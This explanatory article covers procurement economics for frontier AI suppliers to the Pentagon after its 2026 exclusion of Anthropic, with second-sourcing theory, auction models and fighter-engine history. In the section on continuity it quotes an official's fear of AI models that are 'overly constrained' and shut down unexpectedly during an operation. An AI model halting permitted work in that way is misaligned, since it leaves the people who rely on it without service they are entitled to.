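# Competition policy for AI suppliers in national security and defence markets

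## The market for AI in classified work

Competition policy for AI suppliers in national security concerns how many companies can supply a government with capable AI, and who decides which companies those are. Defence and intelligence agencies now use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for work ranging from recruiting and logistics to intelligence analysis and targeting. Very few companies, known as frontier developers, can train a model at or near the highest level of capability available. They are private and build mainly for commercial customers, so an agency that wants their best models has to buy from them.

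The fullest public record comes from the United States. Anthropic's model Claude was the first frontier model on the classified networks of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). In February 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic after the two disagreed over what the military may do with Claude. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of Pentagon research and engineering, later said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, regardless of the dispute.

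### Buyers, sellers and the path to a user

The Pentagon is the central buyer, but intelligence agencies can make their own choices. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, May 2026) cited reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's then unreleased Mythos model despite the ban. Military contractors also buy AI, both for their own engineering and for the products they deliver, so a Pentagon rule about which AI they may use affects much more than the Pentagon's own purchases.

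Suppliers do three kinds of work, and some do more than one. Frontier developers train the models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Oracle run the data centres that host the models, including separate ones for government secrets. Integrators build other companies' models into the software that soldiers and analysts use. The most important integrator here is Palantir, a data analytics company.

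Anthropic trained Claude and brought it onto classified networks through a collaboration with AWS and Palantir, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. Many users accessed it through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers battlefield data and helps commanders choose targets. An officer working in Maven could ask Claude a question without the Pentagon dealing with Anthropic at all.

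*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the US military and its allies. When the Pentagon removed Claude from Maven, ChatGPT and Grok replaced it, while Palantir remained. A buyer can therefore have lively competition among models and still depend on one company for the software around them, so any count of suppliers needs to specify which of these layers it covers.

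### Approval and dependence

A classified network carries information whose release the government believes would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance may use it, and it has no ordinary connection to the internet, so its users cannot use the public version of ChatGPT. A supplier has to install a copy of the model inside the network and keep it up to date.

The Pentagon assigns cloud environments an Impact Level (IL) based on how sensitive their data is. IL5 is for sensitive unclassified data and IL6 is for secret data. Breaking Defense describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Before a system can run on one of these networks, an official must formally accept the security risk. This acceptance, called an authorisation to operate, covers only that system and not the supplier's other products.

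A company can therefore have a contract and still have nothing on a classified network. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Yet by Michael's account, the Pentagon went on to depend on a single model.

Procurement officials use "sole source" to mean both a purchase made from one supplier without competition and dependence on a single supplier. A buyer can become dependent even if it has never skipped a competition. A second source is another supplier that the buyer keeps able to deliver the same capability. A rival with a signed agreement but no authorisation and no connection to Maven would have been of little use to the Pentagon in the week it broke with Anthropic.

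A buyer is locked in when the cost of changing supplier is large enough to deter it from doing so. The Pentagon was not completely locked in, since it did change supplier, but the change was slow. On 6 March 2026 it ordered Anthropic's products off its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 10 September, eight days after that deadline, Michael said the work was about 90% done, even though the defence secretary himself had demanded the migration.

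### How this market differs from an ordinary one

Classified military work has only one customer, a situation economists call monopsony, so a supplier that loses that customer cannot find another. The customer also writes the security rules and decides who may compete. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes a subsequent post by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announcing that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. No commercial customer, however large, could impose such a ban on a supplier.

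Still, "one buyer" is a simplification. In September the Pentagon had to restate its exclusion of Anthropic after remarks by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described an administration not fully aligned on the company. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos also suggests this division. However, the Pentagon's decision still governs military networks.

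Much of the demand is secret. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on contract records that its publisher, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain. The Pentagon did not name the missions behind the July 2025 awards, and in May 2026 it did not disclose when the new models would arrive on classified networks or what it was paying for them. A company deciding whether to pay for security approval therefore has to guess how much work that approval would open up. Outsiders can count the companies with agreements but cannot see how much of the work each one does, so any public estimate of the market's concentration should be treated as rough.

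The developers also earn most of their money elsewhere, whereas a company that builds submarines has no comparable business to fall back on. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) above $47 billion by mid-2026. The whole $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon contract is about 0.4% of that. This somewhat understates the contract's relative size, because the revenue figure includes the share that cloud companies keep, and Anthropic was smaller in February, when it turned the Pentagon down. But even in February, its programming tool Claude Code alone had a run-rate above $2.5 billion, more than twelve times the ceiling.

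Developers can withdraw from defence work, and their staff sometimes press them to do so. Google was the Pentagon's main partner on Project Maven, the programme that produced the Maven Smart System, until it withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over the contract. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance under heavy pressure, some of it from inside the company, according to Scientific American.

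Walking away has been expensive, however. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, in Defense News, 2026) reports that Anthropic says the Pentagon's action has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times what the contract could have paid. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus warned investors that government actions could bring further losses of revenue and damage its reputation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) found the Pentagon listed among those risk factors. The estimate of billions is Anthropic's own, and its lawsuit gave it a reason to overstate the loss. But a large loss is plausible, because a contractor that may not use Claude in its military work may find it simplest to drop Claude altogether.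 The Pentagon's power over a developer comes mostly from its ability to reduce the developer's other sales, and much less from what it pays.

### What competition is for

People who want more competition in this market want different things from it.

Some want competition to bring lower prices and better products. Michael mostly argues from quality. He says the leading model changes every month or so, which means a buyer tied to one developer will eventually have an inferior model. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael led the talks that ended in the break with Anthropic, so his account of user satisfaction is weak evidence about the models, but his argument about changing leaders holds up without it.

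A choice of models does not guarantee a good product, though. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chat portal for unclassified work, added Grok and ChatGPT to Gemini on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Less than two weeks later, an official with access to the portal told DefenseScoop that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal, which offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. That is one person's estimate, but a fourth model would not have added those features.

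Others care about whether work can continue if a supplier fails, leaves or is thrown out. Both sides of the Anthropic dispute raised this concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of a "smooth transition" if talks failed, according to Fortune (2026). The appeals court that later ruled for the Pentagon gave weight to Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Continuity depends more on preparation than on the number of suppliers. One supplier with a long notice period and a rehearsed handover may protect a user better than five whose models have never been connected to the user's systems.

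The remaining aim is to limit power, but people disagree about whose. Michael has said that the military's rules cannot sit "in the hands of one private company". Toh and Mullins share this worry but doubt that signing more companies would solve the problem, because the military would still be renting technology that it has little capacity to oversee. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI, starting with the data systems. Seventeen former national security officials worry instead about the government's power. In an October 2026 court brief, they argued that upholding Anthropic's exclusion would let any administration punish "any company that falls out of favor".

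Those two fears call for different remedies, which can work against each other. If the Pentagon can replace a supplier in a week, that supplier cannot dictate terms, but it also cannot refuse much, even when it has good reason to. Adding suppliers therefore weakens each company and strengthens the officials who choose among them. Someone worried about officials should focus less on the number of suppliers and more on the rules for removing one.

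| Policy | Price and quality | Continuity | Limits on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent contests for each task, open to newcomers | Strong effect | Weak; losers may leave the market | Limits companies |
| Paying a second supplier to stay approved, connected and tested | Adds cost, though it keeps a rival in play | Strong effect | Limits companies |
| Keeping data, prompts and tests in a form that any model can use | Makes switching cheaper | Strong effect once a second source exists | Limits companies |
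| Drawing on suppliers with separate clouds and owners | Little effect | Guards against shared failures | Limits companies |
| Government ownership of data systems, with staff who can run them | Makes for a better-informed buyer | Helps | Limits companies |
| Written reasons and court review before an exclusion | Makes entry less risky | Guards against sudden removal | Limits officials |

Only the measure in the last row does much about officials. It is also the only one a procurement office cannot deliver by itself, because it depends on statutes and judges.

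### Timeline

- **14 July 2025:** The Pentagon announces contracts for Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **26 February 2026:** Anthropic refuses to let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses".
- **27 February 2026:** Trump bans Anthropic from federal agencies, and Hegseth labels it a supply-chain risk.
- **6 March 2026:** The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products, which starts the migration off Claude.
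- **1 May 2026:** The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for its classified networks.
- **August 2026:** A federal judge in San Francisco strikes down one of two designations against Anthropic.
- **10 September 2026:** Michael puts the migration at about 90% complete.
- **25 September 2026:** A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation, 2-1.
- **13 October 2026:** Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case.

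### Who is in and who is out

As of December 2026, the companies with agreements for IL6 and IL7 networks are AWS, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, a young company that NVIDIA backs. Palantir is not one of the eight but remains involved as the owner of Maven. The choice of models is narrower than the number of companies suggests. Michael described Microsoft and AWS as infrastructure companies, there to host models more than to compete with OpenAI's. The frontier developers among the eight are OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. When Michael spoke about Maven in September, he named only ChatGPT and Grok as models its users had tried in place of Claude.

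Anthropic is excluded from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them. This exclusion is narrower than the one announced in February, because the San Francisco judge blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against any dealings between contractors and the company. Sources disagree about whether Claude is entirely gone. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Later that month, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was far from clear that the military had stopped relying on them. Sankar has a commercial interest in his claim, but the press reports Toh and Mullins cite on the military's difficulties date from March, before most of the migration, and he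 is probably right about Maven at least.

The exclusion could still be overturned. By 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged from three earlier reversals that it probably would.

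## What a second supplier costs and what it buys

Whatever the courts decide about Anthropic, the Pentagon now wants more than one AI developer. Washington Technology reported the policy in *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). A second supplier costs money, and economists have argued since the 1980s about when it is worth paying for. They wrote mostly about missiles and aircraft. Their reasoning about bargaining and bidding applies fairly well to AI, but most of what they wrote about costs does not.

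### Hold-up

The usual case for a second supplier starts with a buyer that cannot easily leave the first. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) summarise the theory, which is associated above all with the economist Oliver Williamson. One or both sides make an investment that is worth much less outside their relationship. Because no contract can cover every future situation, they have to renegotiate after the money is spent, and whoever invested can lose part of the return. Economists call this hold-up. Both sides can foresee it, so they tend to invest too little.

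Suppose a rival model would cost an agency $50 million a year, and switching to it would cost another $30 million. If the agency looks only one year ahead, its current supplier can charge almost $80 million before switching would save the agency money. If the rival is already approved and connected, switching costs less, so the current supplier has to lower its price even if the agency never switches.

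A supplier can also hold out for things other than money, such as limits on how the customer uses a model. The customer can likewise demand new terms once a developer has installed its model on a classified network, because hardly anyone else can use that investment. In the February dispute, both sides had already invested in the relationship, and each wanted terms that the other refused.

A second source protects the buyer from hold-up but leaves each supplier more exposed to it. Suppliers therefore have less reason to spend money on security approval unless the buyer commits to something in return, such as a minimum payment or a fair exit procedure.

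### The cost of dividing production

In a factory, the main objection to a second supplier is that it interrupts learning. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) recount how Crawford, studying the cost of aircraft built in the Second World War, found that each doubling of output cut the cost of a unit by a constant percentage. US defence cost analysts commonly use Crawford's version of the learning curve, in which the nth unit costs

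a·n^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly the firm learns. On an "85% curve", each doubling brings the unit cost down to 85% of what it was. That means 2^(−b) = 0.85, so b is about 0.234.

For a large order of N units, total production cost is roughly a·N^(1−b)/(1−b). If two firms make N/2 units each and neither learns from the other, the total becomes 2a·(N/2)^(1−b)/(1−b), which is 2^b times as much. Since 2^b = 1/0.85, or about 1.18, an even split raises total production cost by about 18%. Competition then has to cut prices by 15% to offset this increase, and the buyer must also pay for a second set of tools and tests.

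The penalty rises with the steepness of the curve, from 11% on a 90% curve to 25% on an 80% curve. Giving the second firm a smaller share helps less than one might expect, because that firm then makes too few units to get far down the curve. On the 85% curve, a 75/25 split still adds 15% and a 90/10 split adds 9%.

All of this assumes that both firms build the same product from the same drawings. *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, 2012) examined a harder case, in which two teams had designed different engines for the F-35 fighter. A second design needs its own development and flight tests, and later its own spare parts, repair equipment and software support. The paper estimated that fixed support costs would roughly double. Two AI models are also different designs, so the F-35 engines are the better comparison.

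### What changes with AI

Once a developer has trained a model, another copy costs almost nothing to make. Running the model costs money for chips and electricity, but sending half the questions to a different model doesn't make the rest much more expensive to answer. Training is very expensive, but frontier developers do it mainly for commercial customers and would do it anyway. The Pentagon therefore doesn't have to fund the development of a second model as it did for a second F-35 engine, and most of the 18% penalty disappears.

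The cost of a second AI supplier lies in getting its model ready to use:

- **Approval.** Someone has to prepare the security evidence for the new system and someone else has to review it. According to ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, newer entrants said that the military had cut the time needed to get onto secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or more to less than three.
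- **Integration.** Engineers have to connect the model to the data and software people already use. Rand Waldron, who runs Oracle's government cloud business, told reporters that defence officials were asking cloud companies to prioritise connections with one another, as Washington Technology reported.
- **Testing.** Two models can answer the same prompt differently, so an agency has to test each model on each important task, and test again when a new version arrives.
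- **Reserved computing capacity.** An ordinary customer can rent more chips from a public cloud at short notice. A classified user is limited to the chips already inside the secure data centre, so a standby needs some of them set aside, or a rule about which work stops to make room.

Most of these costs are about the same whether the second model handles a thousand questions a day or a million. The learning penalty, by contrast, rises in proportion to the whole purchase. A second AI supplier is therefore easiest to justify for a service that a whole department uses, and hardest for a small office with one unusual task. *Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel, 2023), a review of second sourcing in US defence, found that a new source of weapons may likewise never repay the cost of qualifying it when orders are small or uncertain. The Pentagon has not disclosed what it pays to bring in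 an AI supplier, so outsiders cannot say how heavily a service must be used to justify a second one.

The first supplier still has some advantage from learning. Its engineers will probably do their second classified installation faster than their first, and users get better with a model they know.

### Lower prices and more effort

A second supplier can push prices down, make both firms work harder, and keep work going if one of them disappears.

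*Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models how a second supplier affects price. One firm develops a weapon and makes the first batch under contract, then a second source bids against it for the rest. The developer knows its own costs and the government doesn't, so it has an incentive to exaggerate them. Under the cheapest contracts that lead it to report truthfully, production stops if it reports high costs, and the government turns to an alternative that costs even more. This discourages exaggeration because the government would really use the alternative. A somewhat weaker AI model could discipline a supplier in the same way, provided that it is approved and the buyer would accept its lower performance.

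The supplier that wins the first contract is hard to beat in the next auction because experience lowers its costs. It only has to bid slightly less than its inexperienced rival, and it can keep the rest of the savings. Luton and McAfee (1986), in *Sequential Procurement Auctions*, found that a buyer should handicap the first winner in the next auction. A buyer of AI could do this by paying for a newcomer's integration work and leaving that cost out when it compares bids.

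The effect on suppliers' effort is less clear. If a buyer can move work between two firms at any time, both have a reason to keep improving. But Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, concluded from their model that a second producer is often of limited value, and that in many cases sole sourcing gives a strictly better expected result. A developer that expects to share later production has less to gain from developing the product well. Letts and colleagues describe this problem in 1980s programmes that required one firm to teach a rival to make its product, where some firms realised they would do better as the firm being taught.

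I think this objection is much weaker for AI models than for missiles. Google can be a second supplier without OpenAI teaching it how to build ChatGPT, and commercial sales pay for better models. The objection still applies to work that only a defence customer wants, such as maintaining a copy of a model on a classified network. A developer unsure of future orders would cut back on that work.

A lower winning price does not guarantee better value. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* studied the effects of a rule requiring US defence agencies to advertise some of their contracts. Advertising widened the set of bidders and lowered award prices, but cost overruns and delays got worse. An AI service needs years of updates and support after the award, so a buyer that picks the cheapest bidder may face the same problems.

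### When bidders stop competing

The simplest way to keep two suppliers in business is to split each purchase between them. Economists call this a split award and have worried about it for decades, because two firms that both expect to win a share have little reason to undercut each other.

Anton and Yao (1989), in *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation*, show that when suppliers know each other's costs, their bids have strongly collusive features, even if the firms never meet or sign anything. The buyer gets an efficient division of the work, however, and may still prefer split awards because the prospect of profit encourages firms to invest beforehand. Anton and Yao (1992), in *Coordination in split award auctions*, explain why this collusive bidding also happens when costs are private. The buyer pays the sum of the two firms' prices for their shares, so either firm can prevent the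 split by asking for too much. Both therefore settle on a price low enough for the buyer to choose the split, and that price does not vary with either firm's actual costs.

*Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, a study of dual sourcing in defence, notes that bidders have a strong incentive to collude unless they are unsure of each other's costs, as they are early in the production of sophisticated technology. This is mildly reassuring for AI, because although developers publish commercial prices, their actual costs are private and change quickly.

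*Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* (Anton, Brusco and Lopomo, 2009) gives a numerical example. Each supplier's cost for the whole order lies between 1 and 2, and making half the order costs 0.2 less than half of that, which gives splitting a built-in cost advantage. A winner-take-all auction costs the buyer 1.67 on average. A split-award auction can cost as little as 1.58, or 5% less, but the price depends on which of many possible equilibria (stable patterns of bidding) the suppliers settle on. In the worst of them, the buyer pays about 1.79, or 7% more than under winner-take-all. The buyer can rule out the bad equilibria by announcing a maximum price for a half share.

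They also obtained real bids from three annual rounds of a US missile purchase. Procurement officials worried that the suppliers were gaming them. Firm A had developed the missile, and firm B had received the technology from A. Each firm quoted a price for the whole order and for various shares of it, and every year the Pentagon split the order even though one firm had offered to fill all of it for less.

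| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest bid for the whole order | 403.92 | 480.33 | 381.51 |
| Price of the split the Pentagon chose | 500.04 | 547.56 | 427.95 |
| Premium for splitting | 24% | 14% | 12% |
| Firm A's share | 86.3% | 66% | 42.9% |

*Prices are in millions of 2005 dollars, multiplied by an undisclosed constant to protect the bidders. The order was about a quarter smaller in year 1.*

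By year 3 the total price was almost the same for every split, between 427.95 and 429.57. Anton and colleagues think both firms had realised that the Pentagon wanted to split the order and padded their bids accordingly. If so, the falling premium is misleading, because the whole-order bids were padded too. But the price per missile fell by roughly a third over the three rounds. Some of that was probably due to learning and some may have been due to competition, but we can't separate the two using data from one programme.

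In their model, the buyer values having two suppliers at some amount k, and the suppliers know it. For a given pattern of bidding, each firm adds the full k to the price of its half share, so the buyer pays 2k extra for something worth k. An official who announces that the Pentagon will never again rely on one provider tells every bidder that k is large. The announcement may still be worthwhile if it persuades companies to seek approval, but it should come with a cap on prices.

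The best argument for splitting a contract is that it can attract new bidders. *Auctions for Split-Award Contracts* finds that, with a fixed number of bidders, a second, smaller contract raises the expected price. Its winner earns a premium, and the winner of the main contract has to receive the same premium because it could have competed for the smaller one. This result can change when taking part is costly. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* likewise found that dual sourcing sometimes lowers total expected cost over two rounds when firms learn and entry is expensive. Entry to classified AI work is expensive, so models with costly entry fit it better than those with a fixed set of bidders.

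CSBA's *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions* (2012), from a Washington defence think tank, used game theory to show that when a buyer splits an order between two suppliers, their bids depend on the number of rounds, the units awarded in each, and how much the loser gets. Some structures lead firms to bid higher. Letts and colleagues report that when the winner took 60% or less of an order, some firms found it more profitable to bid high and accept the loser's share. Readiness is most of the cost of a second AI supplier, so an AI buyer, unlike a missile buyer, can pay that supplier a fixed fee to stay ready and let both firms compete for all the work. The fee still compensates a firm for losing, so it should be no larger than readiness requires.

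### A standby as insurance

That fee buys insurance. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows when it is worth paying.

A warm standby costs F a year. If the main supplier is lost, each day without a working model costs L. Switching takes T1 days without the standby and T2 days with it. If p is the chance of losing the main supplier in a given year, the expected yearly cost is p·L·T1 without the standby and F + p·L·T2 with it. The standby pays for itself if

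p > F / [L(T1 − T2)]

With F = $40 million, L = $2 million, T1 = 180 and T2 = 14, the threshold is 40 / (2 × 166), or about 12%. The buyer should pay for a second supplier if it expects to lose its main one more often than about once in eight years. The $40 million is a fifth of the ceiling on one of the July 2025 contracts.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

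| Input | Lower value | Threshold | Higher value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, yearly cost of the standby | $20m | 6% | $80m | 24% |
| L, cost of a day without a model | $0.5m | 48% | $4m | 6% |
| T1, days to switch without a standby | 90 | 26% | 540 | 4% |
| T2, days to switch with a standby | 1 | 11% | 90 | 22% |

The values for T1 roughly match the approval times that new entrants described, three months and 18 months. Faster approval makes a standby less valuable, because the buyer can bring in a replacement after the loss. Paying extra to cut T2 from two weeks to one day has little benefit.

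T1 has the most public evidence of any input, since the Pentagon has now made such a switch. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, about seven months after the removal order. Claude kept working for much of that time, so the outage was shorter than seven months. The formula uses the number of days without a usable model, which a notice period reduces. If the supplier continues service for 90 days after the break, a buyer without a standby faces 90 days of outage and a buyer with one faces none, which raises the threshold to 22%. With 180 days' notice, the standby prevents no outage. A long wind-down clause is much cheaper than a second supplier, although it doesn't help if the service stops overnight.

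L is unknown and must vary greatly between tasks. Losing a tool that drafts job descriptions would do little harm, because people can write them, but losing one that sorts intelligence during a war could lead to deaths. So an agency probably shouldn't buy a single standby for everything, and should start with the few tasks where a day's outage would do the most harm. For those it may reasonably pay more than the formula suggests, just as people pay more for home insurance than their expected losses.

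The chance of loss, p, is the hardest to estimate. Google left Project Maven in 2018 and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026. That is two losses of an important AI supplier in nine years, or about 22% a year. This rate is above the 12% threshold, but I put little weight on it because two events are too few, and a period that begins and ends with a loss exaggerates the rate. The risk also depends partly on the buyer, which can choose to remove a supplier, as the Pentagon did, and having a standby makes that choice easier and therefore more likely.

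The formula also assumes that the standby survives whatever removed the main supplier. If a quarter of the possible causes would take out both, the threshold rises from 12% to 16%. Savings on price lower the threshold. If the standby's presence cut the main supplier's bill by $10 million a year, the standby's net cost would fall to $30 million and the threshold to 9%.

An agency could find out several of these numbers itself. Suppliers can quote for F, and the model's users can list what they would do without it, which gives a rough value for L. To measure T2, the agency can switch off the main model on a quiet day and time how long it takes to get the work running on the other.

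## What jet engines, rockets and cloud contracts show

The US government has bought fighter engines, rockets and cloud computing sometimes from one supplier and sometimes from several, and its auditors have argued over the results since the 1980s. These older markets show how suppliers responded when a rival appeared. The evidence that a second supplier provides bargaining power and a safeguard against failure is stronger than the evidence that it saves money.

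### Fewer contractors, without clearly higher prices

The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of US aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 to five during the 1990s. Prime contractors sell directly to the government and hire other firms to work under them. The five that remained were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The report also counts suppliers by type of weapon.

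| Type | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Launch rockets | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the fall came before 1998, though the count is rough. For rockets, it lists Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which had merged their launch businesses into one company, United Launch Alliance (ULA), in 2006. It leaves out SpaceX, which was already launching military satellites. The total of two is still correct, because the rocket suppliers in 2020 were ULA and SpaceX.

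Companies merged more when defence budgets shrank. Long gaps between programmes made things worse, because a company that lost one contest often couldn't afford to keep its designers until the next.

The Pentagon's report says that studies have not found a strong link between consolidation and programme prices. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, tested for this link by comparing product markets where the 1990s mergers raised concentration by very different amounts. Where concentration rose more, the Pentagon awarded a larger share of its spending without competition or after a single bid. It also moved from fixed-price contracts towards cost-plus contracts, which repay a supplier's costs and add a fee. But Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in the cost of large weapon systems. They infer that the government, often the only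 customer, had enough buying power to hold prices down.

This finding counts against the usual case for competition. It is less reassuring for AI, because frontier developers depend much less on the Pentagon's business than missile makers do. Cost-plus contracts also make the buyer pay for overruns, so consolidation shifted risk onto the Pentagon even where it did not raise costs.

The Pentagon's measure of competition depends on whether it counts contract actions or dollars. About 90% of its contract actions are competitive, meaning that at least two companies made offers. Measured in dollars, the competitive share averaged 54% over ten years, and for major weapons and equipment it was between 15% and 40%. A count of AI contracts could overstate competition in the same way if companies competed for many small orders but not for one large one.

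### The Great Engine War

In the 1970s the US Air Force depended on one company, Pratt & Whitney, for the F100 engine in its F-15 and F-16 fighters. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, recounts how the Navy dropped out of the programme early on. The Air Force then had to renegotiate with a sole supplier, and the cost rose by $522 million. The lack of a rival can explain only part of that increase, because a smaller order would have raised the price of each engine even with competing suppliers.

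Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine entered service in 1974. It wore out quickly and sometimes stalled, forcing the pilot to shut it down and restart it in flight, which was especially dangerous in the single-engine F-16. According to Camm's 1993 RAND case study, *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, Pratt & Whitney pointed out that the engine met the Air Force's specifications and that the company had warned about high running costs. It would help fix the problems only if the Air Force paid for all the work. This is close to a textbook case of hold-up, although Pratt & Whitney had a fair point about the specifications.

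General Electric (GE) had lost the contests to supply engines for the F-14, F-15 and F-16. In 1975 it spent its own money on a demonstrator based partly on a bomber engine, and in 1979 the Air Force gave it a $79.7 million contract to develop the design. Pratt & Whitney tried to get Congress to cut the funding, which strengthened support for GE within the Air Force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, the Pentagon spent more than $376 million developing GE's engine, the F110. It spent another $600 million making Pratt & Whitney's F100 more durable, so that GE would face a stronger competitor.

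The Air Force split its first order in 1984 and held a new contest each year after that. The table shows how many engines each company won.

| Fiscal year | Pratt & Whitney | GE | GE's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 40 | 120 | 75% |
| 1986 | 159 | 184 | 54% |
| 1987 | 160 | 205 | 56% |
| 1988 | 181 | 147 | 45% |
| 1989 | 159 | 100 | 39% |
| 1990 | 70 | 39 | 36% |
| Total | 769 | 795 | 51% |

GE's first win was smaller than it looks because the Air Force had already ordered 120 engines for 1985 from Pratt & Whitney under the old contract. Still, the two companies' shares changed enough that neither could count on a fixed portion, which should have made it riskier to inflate a bid.

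The Air Force also designed the contest well. Before the first award, it made both companies commit to six years of prices for engines, spare parts and support. Each also had to offer a plan for a second source of critical parts. Many participants told Camm that the warranty mattered most, because it forced each company to reveal how well it expected its engine to perform. They also thought the companies would have designed the same engines without the warranty.

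Estimates of the savings vary. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2007), testimony from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), used Air Force data for the first four years. It put acquisition costs nearly 30% below the programme's baseline estimate, support costs about 16% below and total life-cycle costs about 21% below. The baseline was a forecast, however, and nobody knows what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, drew on the same contest and estimated savings of 11% to 18%. Its average across earlier studies of defence competitions was 14.6%, but it warned of significant inconsistencies among those studies.

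GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that splitting the 1985 engine order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The Air Force accepted the higher cost in return for future savings, more responsive contractors and protection against a halt in production, and GAO judged the decision reasonable. By 1987 the Air Force expected to save more than $4 billion over the life of the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders*, though this was its own forecast for a policy it had championed.

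According to the Congressional Research Service, most studies conclude that the main benefit of competition was more responsive contractors. Once GE was competing, Pratt & Whitney offered improvements earlier than the Air Force had been led to expect.

Competition worked less well when the second company had to copy the first. In the 1980s the Navy paid Pratt & Whitney to build GE's F404 engine from GE's design. Government and industry officials told GAO that responsiveness improved somewhat, but the companies didn't compete on design. Two clouds that host the same AI model are in a similar position. The second cloud can keep the service running if the first fails, but it can't offer a better model.

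### The engine that Congress could not save

Congress wanted the same kind of rivalry for the F-35. In 1996 it required the Pentagon to develop a second engine, which became the F136, made by GE and Rolls-Royce and interchangeable with Pratt & Whitney's F135. The Pentagon tried to end the programme every year from the 2007 budget onwards, but Congress kept funding it until 2011. By then Congress had provided at least $2.5 billion, and the companies considered development almost 80% complete.

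In 2007, three teams estimated the savings that competition would have to produce to cover the cost of the second engine. The estimates account for the costs coming years before the savings.

| Team | Saving needed to break even | Saving in past competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon cost analysts | 25.6% | No estimate |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | 40%, or 18% if the companies also compete for support | 14.6% |
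| GAO | 10.3% to 12.3% | 30% on purchase, 21% over the life cycle |

All three used the same data, and much of the difference in their conclusions comes from what they expected the companies to compete for. GAO put the extra cost of a second engine at up to $4.5 billion. That is about 26% of the $17.6 billion the Pentagon expected to spend on buying engines, but only 8% of the $53.4 billion it expected to spend on developing, buying and maintaining them. GAO assumed that competition could lower all the later costs. The Institute for Defense Analyses was more doubtful because the Pentagon had seldom held a single competition for both purchase and support. The institute also started with a higher estimate of the investment.

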